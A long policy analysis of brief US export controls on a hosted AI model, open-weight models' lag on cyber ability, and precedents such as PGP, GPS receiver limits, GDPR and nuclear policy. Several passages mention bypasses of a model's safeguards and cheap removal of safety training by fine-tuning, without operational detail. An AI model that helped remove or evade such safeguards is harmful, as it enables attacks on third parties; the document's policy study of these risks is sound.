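On 16 July, 16 days after the controls ended, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model at the time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that it came third on a widely used index of general ability, behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot released the weights in late July (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*).

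Kimi K3 was much further behind in hacking. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the same 32-step attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The best models achieved the most serious result, running code of their choice on the target, for about 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare abilities, so the scores do not show what ordinary customers can get. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

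Kimi K3 completed the 32-step attack once in ten attempts, a result compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker who makes seven independent attempts has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once. Unlike the simulated network, however, a real one might have defenders who notice the failed attempts.

To measure the diffusion lag, researchers usually find an earlier closed model that performs about as well as an open one and count the months between their releases. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests in which each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the simulated network, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November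 2025, a lag of nearly seven months.

The table lists the main estimates. It includes estimates from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which summarises the group's measurements, and *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks.

| Ability | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General | Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months |
| General, tests with public data | *How far behind are open models?* | 4–6 months |
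| General, tests with private data | *How far behind are open models?* | 8–10 months |
| Short cyber tasks | UK AISI, July 2026 | 4–5 months |
| Simulated network attack | UK AISI, July 2026 | nearly 7 months |
| Cyber ability overall | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The private tests probably measure general ability better, because a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. That would make the true general lag longer than the usual figure of four months, although only eight of the 17 benchmarks were private. For hacking, UK AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the lag had shortened by July. Epoch AI's October figure does not show that it has grown again, because the two groups use different tests.

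Developers' own comparisons can be much more favorable to their models. In August Z.ai announced that its next model, GLM-5.3, had beaten Fable 5 at finding known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Safeguards may have lowered Fable 5's score if Z.ai tested the public version. Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3 between 6 and 7 months behind.

All these estimates measure how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached. Open models could take more or less time than that to catch up with today's closed models. UK AISI cautions that its result does not predict whether open models will soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

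The controls lasted 18 days, while followers lag by four to seven months. The controls ended before followers had time to match Mythos 5, so diffusion did not defeat them. A year-long ban would have tested the futility view much better.

### The comparison with PGP

Commentators compared the order with the government's failure to contain PGP. In their view, Washington was repeating its mistake by restricting an American product while foreigners developed their own.

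The comparison with PGP fits Fable 5 poorly because Anthropic never gave users a copy of the model. Zimmermann lost control of PGP once a friend had posted it online, but Anthropic was able to turn Fable 5 off within hours. It can also watch for misuse, ban users and improve the safeguards for everyone at once. UK AISI points out that developers permanently lose all these options when they release a model's weights. Because Anthropic had kept control of the model, the order was easy to enforce against it, however weak the order's legal basis.

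PGP is a closer precedent for Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, but PGP ran on a personal computer. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up half a byte, the weights alone fill 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Most users will have to pay a company that owns the chips needed to run the model.

The second reply to the PGP comparison is that chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can stop a shipment in a way that it cannot stop a download. Rozenshtein notes that American export controls on AI dealt almost entirely with chips until June 2026. The letter to Anthropic restricted one of several suppliers, unlike the letters to NVIDIA, which restricted a chokepoint.

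Controls on chips work slowly and have their own gaps. They can make it harder for a rival to train its next model or serve millions of customers, but they do not remove a model that already exists. Moonshot built Kimi K3 despite years of restrictions on chip sales to China. Without them, it might have built a better model or finished sooner, but the lag figures cannot show this because there is no Chinese AI industry with unlimited American chips to compare against. Models also need less and less hardware to reach any given level of ability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models within a year or less.

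The PGP comparison is more useful as a warning that export controls can drive customers to other suppliers. The encryption controls helped foreign companies such as Brokat. A business abroad that lost Fable 5 overnight now has a reason to prefer a model that American officials cannot shut off. UK AISI lists this reliability among the benefits of open weights, since a provider cannot change or withdraw a model that users run themselves.

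### After the controls

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. The company also offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for research. Anthropic had already worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

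The new classifier is easier to attribute to the order. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts more harmless programming requests. The stricter default applied to every Fable 5 user, including the many who would never have attempted an attack. If Anthropic's tests are right, the classifier adds little protection, because other models could produce the results it blocks.

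The dispute also led Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to start drafting a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. The draft scores how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to find. A government using this scale in June would have had to ask whether weaker models could do the same thing. The scale could outlast Anthropic's lead if other developers adopt it, but it was still a proposal when the controls ended.

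Followers have shown hints of similar caution. Z.ai at first limited GLM-5.3 to selected security partners and delayed releasing the weights while it finished safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. This resembles Anthropic's staged release of Mythos, though Z.ai may have had its own reasons. The delay was short, since Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as an open-weight model by mid-October. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

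The legal precedent may matter more than the commitments. Commerce obtained full compliance within hours, with no court ruling on its authority, and reserved the right to impose the controls again. It published no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 suggests that other developers had already understood this, though the threat does not extend to Chinese developers.

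The controls also damaged trust, though relations between the government and Anthropic were already poor. In February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to drop contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* criticises the government for applying export controls selectively to a company it disliked. The official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the loss of trust on Anthropic's response to the bypass. Customers also had reason for distrust, because neither the government nor Anthropic had warned them. Spencer Fane advises businesses to plan for the sudden loss of a model, and expects contracts to start requiring suppliers to show they can provide a substitute.

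## How rules on leading makers become the default for most users

Anthropic's stricter classifier applied to every user of Fable 5. Changing a product for everyone is often easier than changing it for some. This is how a rule on a few companies can end up reaching most of a technology's users, usually in five steps:

1. A rule binds the producers that serve most of the market.
2. Those producers sell one version everywhere, because a second would cost more than it earned.
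3. The feature enters technical standards and components, such as chips and software modules.
4. Followers buy the components or build to the standards, and get the feature along with them.
5. Devices already in use keep the feature, even if the rule changes.

A leading maker can adopt a safeguard without a rule requiring it, but it is then free to remove the safeguard, as DJI did with geofencing. Makers can also skip developing a safeguard if someone else supplies it, as central banks did when they gave software companies a finished module for detecting currency.

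The second step depends on whether a separate version for customers outside the rule's reach would earn back its cost. Suppose a producer has *N* such customers and would earn *m* more from each by leaving the feature out. If the second version costs *F* to design and support, the producer will sell a single version whenever *F* > *mN*. With ten million such customers and a cost of $2 million, a second version pays only if leaving the feature out earns more than 20 cents per customer.

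### Satellite-navigation receivers

Receivers that guide cars can also help guide missiles. In April 1987 the United States, Canada, Japan and four western European countries announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2002). Its members agreed to restrict exports that could help others build missiles.

An old version of the US Munitions List, reproduced in Deltek's *US Munitions List Category XV*, covered GPS receivers designed to work "above 60,000 feet altitude and at 1,000 knots velocity or greater" (18.3 kilometres and 514 metres per second). This wording applied only to receivers designed for both conditions. A ballistic missile exceeds both thresholds, a weather balloon exceeds only the altitude threshold, and an airliner exceeds neither.

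A chip maker could avoid applying for arms-export licences by programming its receivers to stop reporting a position beyond those thresholds. This took a few lines of firmware, and hardly any customers lost anything. Here *m* was close to zero, so a second version without the limits was rarely worth making. Chip makers built the limits into their ordinary products, so companies that bought the chips for phones or cars got the limits too.

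The rule has since changed. Kim (2022), in *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, describes the American categories:

| Type of receiver | Treatment in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial | A mild category on the Commerce Department's list |
| Civilian, designed for aircraft and able to work above 600 metres per second | Commerce's stricter controls on missile technology |
| Designed for military use | The munitions list |
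| Designed for spacecraft | Commerce's list, with licence-free export to 37 allies |

The altitude threshold has gone, and the speed threshold is now slightly higher. The MTCR's international list, the *Technical Annex* (2024), still included satellite-navigation receivers in March 2024. They are in its second category, which members treat more flexibly because most of the items have other uses (MTCR handbook, 2017).

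Nobody seems to have counted how many chips on sale still have the old limits. Data sheets for some common receivers give a top speed of 500 metres per second, just under the old threshold. That suggests the old figure remained in use after the rule changed, though a manufacturer might keep it only because it never tested the chip at higher speeds.

The speed and altitude limits in civilian GPS receivers do not affect drivers, walkers or airline passengers, who never reach them. Satellite companies can buy receivers without the limits. A government with a serious missile programme can design its own receiver, since the format of the civilian signals is public. The limits mainly affect someone who wants to build a missile from cheap parts and lacks the skill to make an unrestricted receiver.

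### The Brussels effect

The best-known theory of how one government's rules spread through companies comes from the law professor Anu Bradford. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union (EU) exports its standards without needing other countries to agree. Companies adjust to European rules to keep European customers, and then often find it easier to follow the same rules everywhere. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions for this:

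- The regulator governs a consumer market too large for companies to abandon.
- It has institutions able to write and enforce rules.
- It has the political will to make those rules strict.
- The rules apply to something that cannot easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas capital can leave.
- Companies cannot easily split production between strict and lax markets, or do not find it worthwhile.

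The last condition, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, is the second step of the mechanism. Its cause can be legal, since global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can also be technical, when engineers cannot separate one market's service from another's, or economic, when one large production run is much cheaper than two small ones. Some companies could split production but don't, because they want the same reputation everywhere.

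The limits on receivers spread even though the fourth condition was not met. Export rules bind sellers, and a chip maker could in principle have moved to a country outside the regime. Few had reason to, probably because the regime's seven founding members included most of the leading electronics producers and the limits were so easy to obey. A rule on producers can therefore spread much like a rule on access to consumers, as long as it doesn't give producers enough reason to leave.

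### Websites after the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on 25 May 2018, is a harder test because obeying it can cost a company money. Many websites earn their income by letting advertising companies track visitors, which European law generally allows only with the visitor's consent.

The GDPR covers websites based in the EU and foreign ones that seek European users. That includes many American sites. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) found that 53% of the 500 most popular sites in the United States were also in the top 500 of at least one EU country. The law does not apply when a site outside the EU serves a visitor outside the EU, so any change in those cases is evidence of a Brussels effect.

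In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after, and recorded which outside companies each site contacted when it loaded. Sites cut these contacts when the law took effect, even where it did not bind them. The total number of contacts then resumed its long upward trend, so the law seems to have delayed the growth rather than stopped it. But the use of cookies from outside companies, a common means of tracking, stayed lower for the rest of the study.

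Companies' privacy policies provide the evidence against a large effect. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* compared weekly copies of 693 websites' policies from November 2017 to October 2019. Many American services rewrote their policies because of the GDPR, but most limited at least some of the new rights to Europeans, and only a small minority gave Americans the full European protections. A summary in ProMarket calls Google and Facebook "outliers, not the norm", though many people had taken their announcements of changes for users worldwide as proof of the Brussels effect.

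Both findings can be right, since a website can remove a tracker for everyone while promising legal rights only to Europeans. Peukert and colleagues also found the largest changes among less popular sites, which may have been less able to run two versions of their site. Their data end in November 2018, when companies were still unsure how far the law reached. Some may have applied it to all users to be safe and only later started treating Europeans differently.

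More recent measurements show that websites behave very differently inside and outside the EU. In January 2025, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026), in *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, loaded the same 420 popular websites from servers in ten countries. The sites made an average of 4.8 connections to trackers when loaded from Germany or Spain, and 9.7 from the eight countries outside the EU. If companies ran the same version of each site everywhere, the two averages would be about the same. The table shows where the sites displayed a cookie banner, the notice that tells visitors about tracking or asks for their consent.

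| Countries where the site showed a banner | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| All ten | 119 |
| Only Germany and Spain | 68 |
| Some other combination | 136 |
| None | 97 |

The 119 sites with banners everywhere are 28% of the total, which Yu and colleagues consider a moderate Brussels effect. That share may overstate the effect, because the other countries' laws generally require some kind of notice too. The EU law changed little for most people outside Europe, and Yu and colleagues describe it as mainly a "Brussels shield" for Europeans.

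Software components made this split easier. Many websites buy their banners from specialist companies, and nearly a quarter of the page loads contacted a service run by one of them, OneTrust, to find out where the visitor was. A second version then costs almost nothing, while the advertising income from tracking may be substantial. So the third step can also work in reverse, when a component makes it easier for many companies to treat customers differently.

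All of these studies lack a clean comparison group, a problem that *Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) finds throughout research on the GDPR. If the law changed websites everywhere, comparing European sites with foreign ones understates its effect. Yu and colleagues compare countries at one point in time, so they can show that tracking is lower where European law applies but not that the law caused the difference. Enforcement probably matters too. South Korea also requires consent in advance, yet only 1.8% of popular South Korean sites showed a banner, while 76% connected to trackers.

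### How strongly defaults hold

Even when a feature reaches most users, they may choose not to use it. *The Limits of Defaults* (White 2021) describes an organ donation experiment in which 82% of participants agreed to donate when donation was the default and 42% agreed when they had to opt in. When participants had to choose with no default, 79% agreed. Most were apparently willing to donate, but many would not take the extra step of opting in.

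*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Defaults had an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In studies of yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised the share who took it by about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely. Of the 58 studies, 46 showed a statistically significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed the opposite effect. Defaults worked better when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

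Averages like these can be too high if researchers publish their successes but not their failures. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for this and found that, if anything, studies with large effects were missing, though they warned that one of their tests is unreliable when results vary this much.

The wider dispute began with a 2022 analysis of 447 effects of *nudges*, changes in how a choice is presented, including defaults. It reported an average effect size (*d*) of 0.43. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data and put the average at 0.04. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the estimate fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43. The data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a nonzero one.

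Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) replies that the near-zero average depends on the reanalysis's assumption that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Because 91% of the published effects are positive, the reanalysis infers that many negative ones went unpublished. But if most nudges do a little and a few do a lot, the published results could be mostly positive even with few negative ones missing. Replication Index estimates an average of 0.37 among the positive effects, with an interval from 0.14 to 0.60. This estimate covers only nudges that work, and a regulator designing a new default cannot know in advance whether it will be one of them.

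The argument has continued in environmental research, where Jachimowicz and colleagues had found defaults less effective. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) estimated that 144 attempts to change behaviour without incentives had an average effect of zero. The evidence on the 11 nudges among them was inconclusive.

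Defaults probably do influence people, though by less than the 2019 average suggests. But these experiments mostly tested choices that people could reverse by ticking a box. Few people know that their phone's navigation chip has a speed limit, and those who know usually can't remove it. So nearly everyone keeps a feature like that, however weak or strong the effect of ordinary defaults.

### How much use a default covers

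The share of use that a default feature covers depends on who makes the products and how many people keep the feature. If regulated producers serve 80% of users, and 90% of those users keep the default, it covers 72% of use (0.8 × 0.9). When followers learn to make an equally good product, this share falls only if they win customers with products that lack the feature.

If a share *c* of the followers' customers also get the feature, coverage is

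*C* = *k* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*]

where *s* is the regulated producers' share of users and *k* is the share of people who keep the default. The table uses invented numbers, with *k* at 90% throughout.

| Regulated producers' share (*s*) | Followers' customers who get the feature (*c*) | Coverage (*C*) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | none | 72% |
| 80% | half | 81% |
| 40% | none | 36% |
| 40% | half | 63% |

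If the regulated producers lose half their market share, coverage also halves if followers ignore the feature. If half of the followers' customers get the feature, coverage drops only from 81% to 63%. Components and standards therefore matter most after the leaders have lost market share.

The decline is slowed further because people keep using devices they already own. Suppose coverage is 72% when the government repeals the rule, every producer drops the feature at once, and people replace a fifth of the remaining old devices each year. Three years later, coverage is still 0.72 × 0.8³ ≈ 37%.

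When a harm consists of many small accidents, 72% coverage can prevent nearly three-quarters of them. But it gives little protection against a harm that a single determined person can cause. Suppose ten people want to cause a disaster, and any of them could do it with an unprotected product. Even if none of them seeks one out, the chance that at least one already has one is 1 − 0.72¹⁰, or about 96%. With 95% coverage, the chance would still be 40%. The real odds are worse because people planning a disaster will look for unprotected products.

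### Defaults that preserve a mistake

The same mechanism can preserve a bad feature, such as the export-grade ciphers that web servers still supported in 2015. A smaller error arose with the navigation limits. The old American rule covered only receivers that could work both above 60,000 feet and faster than 1,000 knots. It did not cover a receiver made for an amateur balloon, which can climb to 100,000 feet but drifts far more slowly than 1,000 knots. Some chip makers programmed their receivers to stop working past either threshold, perhaps because that seemed the safer reading of the rule. Balloonists using these receivers lost contact at 60,000 feet and had to learn which chips to avoid. Removing the altitude threshold from the rule did not fix chips already sold.

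Cookie banners may be a worse mistake. European law required meaningful consent, and websites responded with pop-ups that people see so often that many stop reading them. An early study of the Dutch rules, cited by Yu and colleagues, concluded that they had produced annoying banners without giving people a real choice. The banners have some value, because ignoring one counts as a refusal under European law. In a sample of 36 sites loaded from Germany, visitors who ignored the banner met 48.5% fewer trackers than those who accepted. A browser could refuse tracking automatically on every site, and several American states already require companies to respect such refusals. The EU is now moving towards a similar system, years after banners became the standard way to ask for consent.

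## What the cases have in common and where they differ

A rule on leading producers can lead to a useful safeguard or a nuisance like the cookie banner, and both can spread in the same way. The table compares the cases on features that might explain the difference. AI has separate rows for hosted models, open-weight models and the chips that run both.

| Case | Kind of rule | Leaders' share | Diffusion lag | Physical chokepoint | Can violations be detected? | Do users want the safeguard? | Can one evader do great harm? | What remained |
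|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Access restriction | Over half of world IT sales | Up to a few years | None | Rarely | No, or indifferent | Sometimes | Weak ciphers, reporting duties |
| Dual-use research | Access restriction | One or two laboratories | Months | Bomb materials, DNA suppliers | Only after publication | Researchers disagree | Yes | Review of proposals, DNA screening |
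| Generic drugs | Safety requirement | All sales until patents expire | Set largely by patents | Shipments at the border | Partly, by inspection | Yes | Mostly to its own customers | Trial evidence, approval rules |
| Drug precursors | Access restriction | Nine factories made all ephedrine | 4–18 months | Yes, until recipes changed | Partly | No | Yes, a few tonnes go far | Export notices, fewer home laboratories, phenylephrine |
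| CFC-11 | Safety requirement | About 17 companies made most CFCs | None, the process was old | Chemical factories | Yes, from the air | Mostly indifferent | No | Ban, monitoring, leaking foam |
| Drones | Voluntary geofencing, compulsory Remote ID | DJI, over half | Short | Ready-made drones and parts | Poorly | Mixed | Yes, near aircraft | Remote ID |
| Banknote copying | Voluntary safety measure | A few firms made nearly all colour copiers | None for image software | Copiers and printers | Fake notes yes, copying no | Indifferent | No | Banknote detection, yellow dots |
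| Hosted AI models | Access restriction | A few American companies | 4–7 months | The company's servers | Yes, by the company | Mixed | Possibly | Stricter classifier, legal precedent |
| Open-weight AI models | Few rules so far | Several developers, many Chinese | None once released | None, apart from chips | No | Mixed | Possibly | Every downloaded copy |
| AI chips | Access restriction | One company dominates production | Probably years | Yes | Partly | No | Only with many chips | Controls still in force |

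Some of these entries are judgements, and a few measure slightly different things. The lag for drug precursors, for example, is the time traffickers needed to replace lost supplies. The leaders' share column is the least useful because it barely varies. Every case began with a few producers who dominated something, so the table cannot show what happens in a market of many small firms.

### Information, goods and substitutes

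Information escaped control sooner than manufactured goods did. PGP reached other countries almost at once, and withheld research details came out within months, whereas a generic drug company needs a factory before it can sell a tablet. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for RAND, describes the same difference in nuclear policy. The United States guards its weapons designs, but efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons concentrate on fissile material, weapons tests and missiles. Nobody can take back a leaked secret, and another country's scientists may reach the same result independently.

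Drug precursors are an exception. They are physical goods, yet traffickers got around the controls quickly because they could make methamphetamine from other chemicals. The hydrogen bomb article is an exception in the other direction, since its publication does not seem to have enabled anyone to build a bomb. A restriction lasts longer when the harmful act needs something scarce that has no substitute, which is often but not always a physical object. The weights of a hosted AI model, for example, are pure information, but they are hard to obtain as long as they stay on the developer's servers.

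### Rules at the point of sale

A government can regulate producers that follow the leaders if they need its permission to sell. The FDA's approval rules, the Remote ID rule for factory-made drones and the Montreal Protocol's trade bans all worked this way. The American encryption controls did not, because foreign sellers didn't need American permission.

Permission to sell matters less to people who don't use the ordinary market, such as hobbyists who build their own drones and buyers of illegal drugs. It also protects buyers only in the market it covers, as the poisoned cough syrups showed. A company that can easily tell its customers apart may follow the rule only where it has to, as many websites did after the GDPR.

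This kind of rule fits open-weight AI badly because downloading a free file involves no sale. But a business that builds a product on the weights does sell something. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that the EU's revised product liability law already covers companies that deploy modified models. Liability gives those companies a reason to keep the safeguards, but it does little about someone who downloads a model to commit a crime.

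### Detection and punishment

Heavy penalties did little while violations stayed hidden. Suppose a manufacturer gains *g* by breaking a rule, has a chance *p* of being caught, and pays a fine *F* if caught. If it cares only about money, it obeys when *pF* > *g*, so the fine has to exceed *g*/*p*. A foam maker that saves $150 a tonne on 1,000 tonnes gains $150,000. If inspectors catch half of all violators, a fine just over $300,000 is enough to deter it. If they catch one in a thousand, the fine has to exceed $150 million, which a small factory could not pay.

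CFC-11 is the best example of detection working, but the conditions were favourable because the foam makers had a tolerable alternative and the Chinese government was willing to act. Unannounced drug inspections found many more problems than announced ones, but nobody has shown how much they reduced harm to patients. Remote ID signals are of little use to police who cannot read them or look up the drone's owner.

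### Features nobody bothers to remove

Safeguards that users want, such as the approval rules for generics, tend to survive. The banknote detectors are also still in use, though hardly anybody wanted them. A feature seems to survive if nobody has a strong reason to remove it.

A safeguard that users resent lasts only if its supplier is willing to keep it or the law requires it. DJI dropped its no-fly zones, while Remote ID continues because the FAA requires it. Anthropic's stricter classifier annoys programmers by blocking harmless requests, and Anthropic has said it will work to reduce these mistakes. Doing so could make the classifier easier to keep or gradually weaken it.

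Bad features persist through neglect as easily as good ones. The weak ciphers stayed on web servers for 15 years after the export controls ended. Vermeer notes that export-grade encryption was also implicated in flaws researchers found in 2023 in TETRA, a radio standard that public safety organisations use around the world. Vermeer also lists lasting distrust of the NSA among the harms of the encryption dispute.

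Access restrictions left more of these harmful remnants than safety requirements did. One plausible reason is that companies often comply with an access restriction by making their ordinary product worse, and ordinary customers are then left with it. The encryption controls weakened browsers, and the limits on cold medicine put an ineffective decongestant on open shelves. A safety requirement is at least meant to improve the product. There are exceptions on both sides. Suppliers began the useful practice of screening DNA orders partly because they feared a law against making smallpox. The yellow dots, which came from an effort to protect the currency, can expose a whistleblower.

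### RAND's four technologies

Vermeer asks which earlier technology AI most resembles and compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering on four features: serious risks, both civilian and military uses, a high cost of entry, and physical assets that a government can control. Nuclear technology has all four features. Encryption is the only one of these technologies with no physical assets worth controlling.

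Vermeer does not pick a single winner, because the answer depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor, governments could borrow from nuclear policy, perhaps including an international agency.
- If it carries little risk, private groups could set standards by agreement, as they do for the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap to build, genetic engineering is a better model than encryption.

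In genetic engineering, researchers created the norm themselves. In the 1970s biologists voluntarily paused certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, and agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. Laboratories everywhere observed the pause. Vermeer attributes this to a small community that agreed on the danger and could rely on trusted scientific bodies to organise the discussion.

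That agreement did not extend to later techniques. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies, and other researchers who had known about the work had not stopped it. There has been even less agreement about AI. A 2023 call to pause some AI research failed at once, and many of its signatories carried on as before.

In discussing encryption, Vermeer warns policymakers to distrust any plan that depends heavily on controlling the distribution of software or model weights, and to avoid rules that set national security against the success of their own companies. The first warning applies well to open weights but less well to hosted models, as the shutdown of Fable 5 showed. The second applies to both.

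Vermeer also argues that encryption policy worked at first because officials and academics agreed on norms, and failed when that agreement broke down. The voluntary review of cryptography papers had a more mixed record than this suggests. The agreement may also have been more a result of circumstances than a cause of success, since agreeing was easy while few people outside government needed encryption and became much harder once banks and software companies did.

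### Open weights and copied software

People can change an open-weight model less than they could change PGP. PGP's users had the source code, so volunteers abroad could improve the program. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) explain in *Open-Access AI* that someone who downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data. That person can adjust the model's behaviour but cannot rebuild it on a different design, and has to wait for the original developer to publish a better one.

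Copying therefore spreads a fixed capability more easily than it spreads the ability to make progress. This limit offers little protection if the fixed capability is already dangerous, because removing a model's safeguards is far easier than improving the model. Nobel and colleagues put the cost of removing them at less than $200. The limit also doesn't slow companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai, which train their own models.

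Hosted models are not always safer in this respect. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted OpenAI model, by retraining it on ten examples through OpenAI's service for under $0.20. A developer that sells this kind of retraining gives up some of the control that hosting provides, unless it also checks how customers use the service.

Price gives users another reason to choose open weights. UK AISI found that, on tasks that both models solved every time, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task at list prices and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Generic drugs also won most of their market by being cheap. But a generic has to pass the FDA's test before it can be sold, and no regulator requires an equivalent test of DeepSeek's model before Americans can download it.

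### Chips and uranium

People who want to govern AI through its hardware usually compare chips with uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) accepts that the supply of chips is highly concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. But the commentary argues that other companies can learn to make both the chips and the machines, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so export controls work only for a limited time.

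Drug precursors may be a closer comparison to AI chips than uranium is, since control of the nine ephedrine factories mattered only until methamphetamine producers found another recipe. AI developers can also substitute, for example by using more chips that are weaker. But a chip industry presumably takes far longer to copy than a drug recipe, so the chip chokepoint should last longer.

Smuggling is the more immediate problem. Gomes reports that by December 2025 the US Justice Department had broken up a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted NVIDIA chips in about eight months. The case shows that investigators can catch chip smugglers, but not how many they miss. Gomes cites it as evidence that restrictions push activity out of sight, along with a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their employees used prohibited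 AI tools. The survey is weaker evidence because those employees were breaking company policies, and a rule on suppliers might work differently.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that the 43 studies it reviews often draw on nuclear policy without treating it as a template. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and cite its boldest proposals to make similar ideas about AI seem worth discussing. The review argues that differences between the two technologies can also be useful, because they can show when a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a good reason to study the analogy, but it gives no reason to expect AI policy to turn out as nuclear policy did.

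AI differs from nuclear weapons in some important ways. Chips give off no radiation for inspectors to detect, and nuclear policy has no equivalent of publishing a model's weights. AI has also had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to persuade rival governments that they face the same danger. AI Frontiers adds that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of an AI system rises gradually with its performance. If so, a lead of a few months is worth more in AI than in nuclear weapons for economic and military competition. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a particular dangerous ability, which an old model may already have.

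The failure of the Baruch Plan is relevant to all rules on leading producers. After the Second World War, the United States proposed that an international body control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem by giving developing countries extra years to comply and paying to convert their factories. The American letter to Anthropic offered foreign developers nothing, so they had no reason to adopt its terms.

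### Objections to arguing from precedent

With only eight cases, anyone who checks enough features will find one that fits the outcomes by chance. Suppose a writer considers 20 features, each present or absent at random in every case. The chance that at least one matches the outcome in all eight cases is 1 − (1 − 1/256)²⁰, or about 8%. If the writer allows one exception, the chance rises to 51%, and with two exceptions it is 96%. Every pattern above has exceptions, so counting the cases that fit a pattern provides almost no evidence for it.

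The better evidence comes from studying individual cases. Researchers traced the weak ciphers to the export rules, and compared American states that had limited sales of cold medicine with states that had not yet done so. A cause established this way doesn't depend on how many other cases fit. The same cause may not apply to AI, but a critic can ask a specific question about it, such as whether AI developers have a substitute for advanced chips.

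Writers also choose their cases after they know the outcomes. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, argues that this makes people too pessimistic about controlling technology, because they remember failures of control better than technologies that nobody built. For instance, governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned.

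This also answers the complaint about numbers, but only partly. Many of the 160 cases still need proper study, and Maas accepts that motives are hard to establish. A government may give up a weapon because it is dangerous, or because it is expensive and doesn't work. Most of these cases also concern whether to develop a technology at all, which differs from regulating a company that already sells it.

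In their report for California, Bommasani and colleagues instead concentrate on moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. This helps to identify causes, but it also fills the sample with missed opportunities, which helps explain why the lessons favour early action. They warn that no two situations are entirely parallel.

The lack of a control group is a harder problem, because when every country joins a treaty, none remain outside it for comparison. For the Montreal Protocol, atmospheric measurements and the behaviour of individual factories are a reasonable substitute, but claims about norms seldom have comparable evidence.

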